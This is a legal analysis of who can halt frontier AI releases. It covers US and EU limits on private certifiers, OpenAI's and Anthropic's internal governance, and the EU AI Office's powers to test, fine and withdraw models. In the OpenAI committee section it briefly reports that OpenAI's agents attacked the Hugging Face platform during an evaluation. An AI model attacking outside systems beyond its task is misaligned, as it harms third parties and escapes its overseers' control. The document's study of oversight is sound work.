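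A bad report does not stop a release either. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Only the Attorney General can then seek the main penalties, which apply to failing to have the audit done or failing to follow the framework. They run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's one outright ban, which starts a year earlier, prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The auditor has no role in this filing requirement, which carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

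### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

A notified body's certificate, unlike an Illinois audit report, can be a condition of sale. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a testing organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority, a public authority in its member state. It has to show that it is competent, insured, and independent of the companies it will assess and of their competitors. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the organisation relies on an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. The organisation can start work as a notified body only if nobody objects.

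The notification specifies the kinds of AI system and assessment that the body may handle, so a recipient should check that the certificate falls within them. Under the Act, these bodies mainly assess high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The provider of such a system may check its own compliance if official technical standards exist and it has fully applied them. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. Providers check their own compliance for most other high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for the product, which often involve a notified body too.

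None of this covers general-purpose models themselves, and the Act's separate rules for them do not require a notified body's certificate. If a company builds a face-recognition system on a frontier model, a notified body may certify the system, but the certificate does not approve the model for other uses. A developer that presented it as doing so would be claiming an approval the body had no power to grant.

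### American limits on private power

A legislature might want to go further and let a private certifier decide whether a model may be released. US courts limit this through the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts private actors' use of Congress's power. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had let a large majority of coal producers, acting with the miners, set working hours and wages that also bound producers who disagreed. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests could conflict with those of the businesses they governed.

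Congress then passed a new coal law. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

Courts have since had to decide how much control a government agency must have over a private body. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private body that writes and enforces doping and safety rules for American racing under a 2020 statute. At first, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject the Authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute, and could not change them on policy grounds. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. The following month, Congress gave the FTC power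 to change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the amendment had cured the problem with rule-making, but it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers because the Authority could investigate and penalise people before the FTC had looked at the case. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later. It thought the FTC's power to write rules for enforcement, and to review penalties afterwards, was probably enough.

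*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* was also decided on the timing of review. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It was trying to expel Alpine through an expedited procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission could review an expulsion only after it had taken effect, when Alpine might already be out of business. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the Commission had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and let FINRA continue its own hearing.

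A dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, comes closer to certification. Federal rules required a private actuary to certify the rates in certain state contracts, using standards written by a private board. The Fifth Circuit upheld the requirement in 2021 because the federal health department had reviewed and accepted the standards and had final approval of the contracts. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, three justices wrote that the private board's role raised a serious constitutional question.

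The Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telecommunications companies pay into a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company estimates the fund's costs and the industry's revenue, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the contributions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice. The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The Federalist Society compares the arrangement to the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

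The challengers had complained that the FCC in practice just accepted the company's figures, and under its rules the figures count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. They still lost, which suggests that an agency's power to revise a private decision matters more than how often it does so. But the company was "just doing arithmetic", according to the ruling as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025). An AI evaluator has to judge which dangers matter and how much risk is tolerable, so courts may be less willing to accept an agency that never disagrees with its evaluator.

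Three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside the conflicting horseracing judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of that decision. The reasoning in the 2024 opinions is still useful, but anyone relying on them needs to check what each court decided afterwards.

These cases all concern federal schemes, but a Californian or Illinois certifier gets its power from a state, so a challenger would rely on the state's constitution and the federal guarantee of due process. California's courts generally require the Legislature to settle the fundamental policy itself and to provide safeguards against misuse of the power it delegates. On due process, two old planning cases reached opposite results. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours veto a home for the elderly poor, because the neighbours could refuse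 consent for selfish or arbitrary reasons. In 1917 it had upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners of the street frontage agreed. The Court treated those owners as lifting a ban that the city had validly imposed. A state that wanted private certifiers to approve models would likewise describe them as lifting a valid ban, while a developer would compare them to Seattle's neighbours.

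### European limits on delegation

The EU rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two Belgian private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. An Italian steel company challenged the levy and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution can delegate only powers it has itself, must do so expressly, and may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review against objective criteria. The Court reasoned that giving an outside body wide discretion transfers responsibility for policy to someone the treaties did not choose.

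In 2014 the Court decided how this applied to the European Securities and Markets Authority, a public agency created by the EU legislature. EU law allowed the agency to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court rejected an argument by the United Kingdom, then a member state, that this gave the agency too much discretion. The agency could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it. It had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months, and courts could review its actions.

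The EU legislature could therefore probably give a specialised AI agency the power to halt a model, if it defined the conditions as tightly. Giving a private company the same power would be much riskier under *Meroni*. The AI Office doesn't raise this problem because it is part of the Commission. Notified bodies are easier to defend than a private company with wide discretion, because legislation sets the requirements they apply, public authorities supervise them, and the AI Act requires a procedure for appealing their decisions.

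### Running the test on three designs

The American and European cases support a working test of whether a public body keeps the final decision. Three questions make it easier to apply.

1. Can a public body reverse or change the certifier's decision because it disagrees with it, and not only because the certifier broke a rule?
2. Can it do so before the decision causes harm that a later ruling could not repair?
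3. Did a legislature or public body set or approve the standard that the certifier applies?

A "no" does not prove that the certifier's power is void, especially under state law, but it shows where a challenger will aim.

The enacted SB 813 passes this check easily, because an IVO makes no decision with legal effect. The agency chooses the IVOs, developers decide whether to hire one, and a court decides how much weight to give an audit. A customer or insurer might refuse to deal with a developer without an IVO report, but that would be a commercial choice, not a use of state power.

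The 2025 version is much more doubtful. The Attorney General could not have modified an MRO's plan, which resembles the FTC's original position in the horseracing case. The Attorney General could have revoked the MRO's designation, but the bill gave no way to overturn a single wrong certificate. Under the original defence, a court would have had to dismiss an injured person's negligence claim because of a private verdict it could not re-examine. The best argument for the bill is that legislatures may limit liability, and that this one would merely have tied the limit to a private assessment. That argument is stronger for the amended version, in which the Attorney General set baseline requirements and a court could hear evidence against the certificate, and that version would probably have survived a legal challenge.

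The hardest case is a hypothetical law that bans the release of a frontier model unless a private certifier approves it, with no appeal to a public body. If the law only required the model to be "acceptably safe", the answer to all three questions would be no. *Alpine* would be the developer's best precedent, since a refusal could use up most of a model's commercial life before any official considered the matter. The state could reply that expulsion destroys an existing business, while refusal only leaves a new product off the market, and that American law already lets private certifiers decide whether some products may be used. For example, employers may use many kinds of electrical equipment only if it has been certified by a private laboratory that the federal workplace safety agency recognises. But those laboratories test against detailed product standards, and no comparable standards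 yet exist for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough.

Lawmakers could repair the hypothetical law by having a public agency adopt the safety standard and letting that agency reconsider any refusal in full within a few weeks. A proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2026 raises the same issue. In the passages that the Assembly committee quotes, qualified third parties would test the most powerful models, and the release of any model that fell short would be "blocked or reversed". Amodei's comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration, a public agency. If such an agency decided whether to block a release and the testers only advised it, the proposal would fit *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research*. If a failed test blocked the release automatically, the proposal would have the same weakness as the hypothetical law unless the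 agency could review the result in time.

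## Checking whether a company's own board, trust or evaluators can stop a release

A developer can hold back its own model without a statute, because nobody can normally force a company to sell. The constitutional limits on private certifiers therefore do not apply to a board that refuses to release a model. An outsider needs to find out who inside the company can block a release, and whether the chief executive, the investors or the board itself can take that power away when it becomes inconvenient.

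### Where the power comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a corporation's business unless the statute or the charter (the founding document, or certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. A board can therefore stop a release by majority vote without any special clause. A committee, a trust or an outside evaluator needs a document that gives it that power, and some of these documents are much easier to change than others.

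| Instrument | Who can usually change it | Who can usually enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and stockholders together; in a nonprofit without members, the board | Stockholders; for a nonprofit, the state attorney general |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and often the board alone | The same people |
| Board resolution | The board, by another vote | In practice, the board |
| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement or trust law names |
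| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The parties; outsiders only if the contract was meant to benefit them |
| Published safety policy | The company | Usually nobody, unless a law requires the company to follow it |

The check has four steps:

1. Read the instrument and look at the verbs. A body that may "oversee", "review" or "advise" cannot stop anything. One that may "approve", "require" or "halt" perhaps can. A power over releases may not cover training or use inside the company.
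2. Find out who can amend the instrument, and whose consent they need. A duty to notify someone is not a duty to get that person's agreement.
3. Find out who appoints and removes the members.
4. Find out whether anyone outside the company can sue if it ignores the body.

Board members whom nobody can remove are independent, but their independence can alarm investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with lasting powers. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the board was "an ill-considered arrangement". A year after the announcement, Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee.

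### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the subsidiary that built and sold its models. On Friday 17 November four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples.

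OpenAI's board clearly had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. A majority of its members could do so, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Brockman resigned that day. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her within three days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The staff said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and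 Sutskever himself.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft had no legal means of reversing his dismissal, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made a mass resignation believable. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so staff could expect to carry on much the same work there.

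The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without warning the main stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Fortune nevertheless describes the dismissal as "reportedly in part over safety concerns", and the directors who commissioned the review had gained their seats through the settlement. On either account, the board dismissed an executive but did not order a halt to any model.

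One explanation for the reversal is that employees did not accept the board's authority. Almost all of them were ready to leave, and the board could not run a laboratory without researchers. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. If this explanation is right, a better-run dismissal would also have failed, because Microsoft's offer would still have been open.

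Another explanation is that the board had not prepared a process. It had not chosen a successor who would stay on its side, and it had no understanding with Microsoft. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. Toner defended the secrecy in a 2024 interview, saying the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors stayed silent afterwards.

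The second explanation has more direct evidence, because the review and the letter both describe specific failures of process. But nobody can know how staff would have reacted if the board had explained the dismissal properly. The explanations also overlap, since some employees probably rejected the decision because they had heard no reasons for it. Better preparation might have won some of them over, but it would not have removed the job offers or the share sale.

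### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company completed the change in October 2025, and its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit still appoints and can remove the corporation's directors through special Class N shares.

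The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted a set of conditions. The nonprofit's board keeps a Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The corporation's charter must require its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission (ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and not the stockholders' financial interests.

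This is a real power to halt, but it depends on several documents. The nonprofit board set out the committee's authority in a written consent, a form of board resolution, dated 15 September 2024. The memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The memorandum does not mention halting training. The committee might be able to halt training under its general power to require safety measures, since it also oversees model development, but OpenAI could dispute this.

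OpenAI's memorandum with California is ambiguous about whether the committee's halting authority can be changed. It says the committee "has and will continue to have" that authority, but it also requires the nonprofit to give California advance notice of material changes to it. California could argue that the quoted phrase makes the authority permanent, and OpenAI could reply that the notice requirement implies it can change. The nonprofit board may also give up its Class N shares, and many of its rights over the corporation last only as long as it holds them. The memorandum is harder to undo, because it ends only if both sides agree in writing.

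The committee's members sit on the nonprofit's board, and most of that board's members are also directors of the corporation. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the corporation's board. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley argued that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors, since they would mostly be dismissing themselves. OpenAI promised to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year. By September 2026 it had added two directors, but each joined both boards.

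OpenAI's committee does better on the fourth step than most companies' internal bodies. California can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the corporation released a model against the committee's decision, the nonprofit could sue under its contract or replace the directors. If the nonprofit did nothing, California could sue it as the party that signed the memorandum. A member of the public who objected to the release would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

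Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This partly answers an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the restructuring was approved that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The testimony also gives some support to the view that the 2023 board lacked preparation, since OpenAI accepted delays that a standing committee requested through a regular review. But a delay threatens a company far less than the loss of its chief executive, and there are no public details of when or why the committee asked for these delays.

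The committee may also lack the means to learn of a problem in time. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings.

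### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave its outside body power over directors, not releases. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, and it is also entitled to notice of certain major corporate actions. According to Anthropic, the board still makes the important decisions. To stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people willing to vote for a halt.

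The trust has a majority on Anthropic's board only when its seats are filled. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in October 2026, four of them for directors elected by the trust. One of those four was vacant, which left three trust-elected directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him without another director's support until the trustees filled the vacancy.

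Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, by a supermajority that grows over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The trustees can also agree changes with the stockholders. They could agree changes with the directors too, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. As loops notes, the company's charter does not contain the failsafe, so it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the exact majority needed.

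The planned stock-market listing shifts this balance towards the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, provides for a single share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The share carries no vote on the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust by acting with employees. If so, a failsafe that its designers presented as protection for stockholders would largely serve the people running the company.

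Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their successors. This protects them from dismissal by investors, but it also means nobody outside the company chose them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. If so, the trust might remove a dishonest executive but never elect directors who would stop the release of a profitable model. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee made up of two trust-elected directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

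Few people could go to court over any of this. The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to serve an aim and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue. The trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Delaware also lets stockholders sue over whether directors have balanced profit against the public purpose, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so a listing would allow far more investors to sue. Many of those investors would want more releases, however, and courts would still defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

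### Safety policies that a company can rewrite

Both companies have also promised in published policies to stop under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fail to keep up with stronger models. One critic of Anthropic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

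The comparison to Ulysses was legally poor, because he could not untie himself, whereas Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, which had no veto. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a serious argument for the change, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the old promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which is usually when a competitor is close behind. Trustees who disliked the change could have advised against it or used their power over directors.

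OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra as the model approached that level in cyber operations, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated Astra as critical before it had updated the framework to specify the safeguards for such models. OpenAI had announced new safeguards and a coming update to the framework on 18 August.

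A statute can make such a policy enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law. Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level. Whether the law enforces a promise to stop therefore depends on which document contains it, and the company can still drop an enforceable promise by publishing a revised framework.

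### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge by itself gives an evaluator the power to block a release. Anthropic is also unlikely to grant a veto, because Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting the evaluators but leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole, and an evaluator with a veto could slow Anthropic alone. Unless a company can show a clause granting a veto, it is safest to assume that its embedded evaluators can only report, like the external auditor in the White House Accord.

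Reports can still lead to a halt if they reach someone who can order one. An evaluator who had seen the suspicious activity at OpenAI in June could have told the Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to order a halt but apparently lacks the staff. An evaluator who reported only to the managers running the tests would have added much less. The evaluator's contract should name who receives the findings and state whether the evaluator may go to a regulator or the public without the company's permission. It also matters whether the company can end the contract after an unwelcome report.

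A contract could go further and make release conditional on the evaluator's written approval. It would need to specify which models it covers and what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. The evaluator would also need a quick remedy. American courts often award money for a broken contract instead of ordering the other side to perform it, and money is little use once the company has released a model. If the evaluator and the company later agreed to drop the condition, the public would normally have no right to object.

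## Comparing what certifiers and public officials can compel

A developer that refuses to show its model to a private evaluator has at worst broken a contract, but if it refuses the European Commission, the Commission may fine it at least several million euros and possibly more than a billion. Private certifiers and public officials differ on six points: access to information, entry and testing, the power to stop a model, penalties, liability for mistakes, and review by courts. The Commission already has powers to compel developers, and a bill in the US Congress would give some of these powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

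### The AI Office and the rules for models

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which created it in January 2024. SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* reproduces the AI Act's definition, under which references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". A developer challenging a decision by the Office therefore sues the Commission.

Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a national regulator worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more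 than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these enforcement powers. It amended nothing between Articles 77 and 95 or between Articles 99 and 111, so Articles 88 to 94 and 101 keep their 2024 wording. It did give the AI Office separate powers over some AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), including most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Officials can investigate a chatbot in some ways that they cannot use on the model inside it.

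The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer should check its model's release date before accepting that it has broken a rule.

### Information requests

Complaints and expert warnings can prompt the Commission to investigate. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain about its provider. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a formal warning about a model. The rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority of the panel to support the warning.

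The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It may ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

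The Commission first used this power in August 2026, probably on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is likely to know. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests.

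Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright compliance and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The sources also leave some doubt about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The Omnibus introduced the same distinction for AI systems. Under the new Article 75a, a simple request must state that the company has no obligation to reply, although any reply must be correct.

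Article 91, which governs models, contains no such category. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said beforehand that information requests "will become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mondaq also treats requests to model providers as binding. The better view is that a provider must answer a request under Article 91, whatever its title. A recipient should still check which article the letter cites, because a simple request under Article 75a is voluntary. If the Commission wrongly stated in an Article 91 letter that a reply was optional, it would have trouble fining a provider that relied on that statement and did not reply.

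The requests were a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had been involved in several incidents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In the latest step made public, a month later, the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

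### Testing a model and entering a building

If documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risk. In either case the Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the practical rules. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train its model to pass them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments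 for this work.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with the provider or its competitors in the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. A private testing firm appointed this way gets access that the provider might never have agreed to in a contract.

The articles on models do not let officials enter a developer's offices, but for AI systems that the Office supervises, the Omnibus lets them enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Officials may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act. The rules on models are part of that Act, so the Commission could argue that evidence from an inspection of a chatbot's maker is usable in a case about the model behind it. An inspection would be less useful against a developer whose main offices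 are in the United States.

### The power to stop a model

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these measures requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to carry them out, so a request to withdraw a model is a halt order.

The law is less clear about what the Commission must prove first. The Commission can demand risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would argue that the EU legislature cannot have meant the harshest measure to need the least evidence. The Commission could reply that it may need to remove a model quickly when the provider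 refuses to allow an evaluation. Even if the Commission's reading is correct, it would need strong evidence in practice because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate.

The power to withdraw a model from the market does not clearly cover training or use inside the company. A withdrawal order would not have stopped the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. To reduce systemic risk, the Commission might be able to demand safeguards for internal work, but the provider could dispute this, especially for a model it had never released. A recall also has little effect once people have downloaded the model's weights.

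Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. It may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

This power may be open to challenge. The Commission wrote the regulation under AI Act clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of legislation but cannot add a new power to it. The AI Act has no article on interim measures against models, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act expressly allows interim measures against online platforms. The Commission's best answer is that the AI Act already lets it restrict a model and act without a prior hearing in an emergency, and that the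 regulation only describes how it will do so. That answer is plausible, but a developer that received such an order could seriously argue that part of it exceeded the Commission's powers.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot object to an order only because the Commission skipped it.

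### Hearings, fines and courts

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider and review the measure promptly. Under these rules, lack of detail alone would be grounds to challenge a letter like the one Anthropic received from the US government in June.

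Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only outside lawyers and experts whom the provider names in advance can see most of the remaining file in full.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It has five years to impose the fine, but investigative steps such as a request for information restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

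Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on time limits, but it cannot create a power that the Act lacks. For AI systems, the Omnibus does allow daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Without daily penalties for models, a rich developer might treat a fine over a model as a fixed cost, although the Commission could start new proceedings if the developer kept disobeying.

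A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For a withdrawal order, they can only decide whether it was lawful and annul it if it was not. The order stays in force during the case unless the provider asks the court for a stay and the court grants it.

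### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US statute gives an official comparable powers over frontier models. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in the House on 23 July 2026 that would do so, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). There is no public sign that it has advanced since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

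Lieu's draft of 13 July would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it through an online service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A laboratory that had built a dangerous model but never sold access to any AI system would not be covered. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, so officials could widen or narrow the law's coverage without a vote in Congress.

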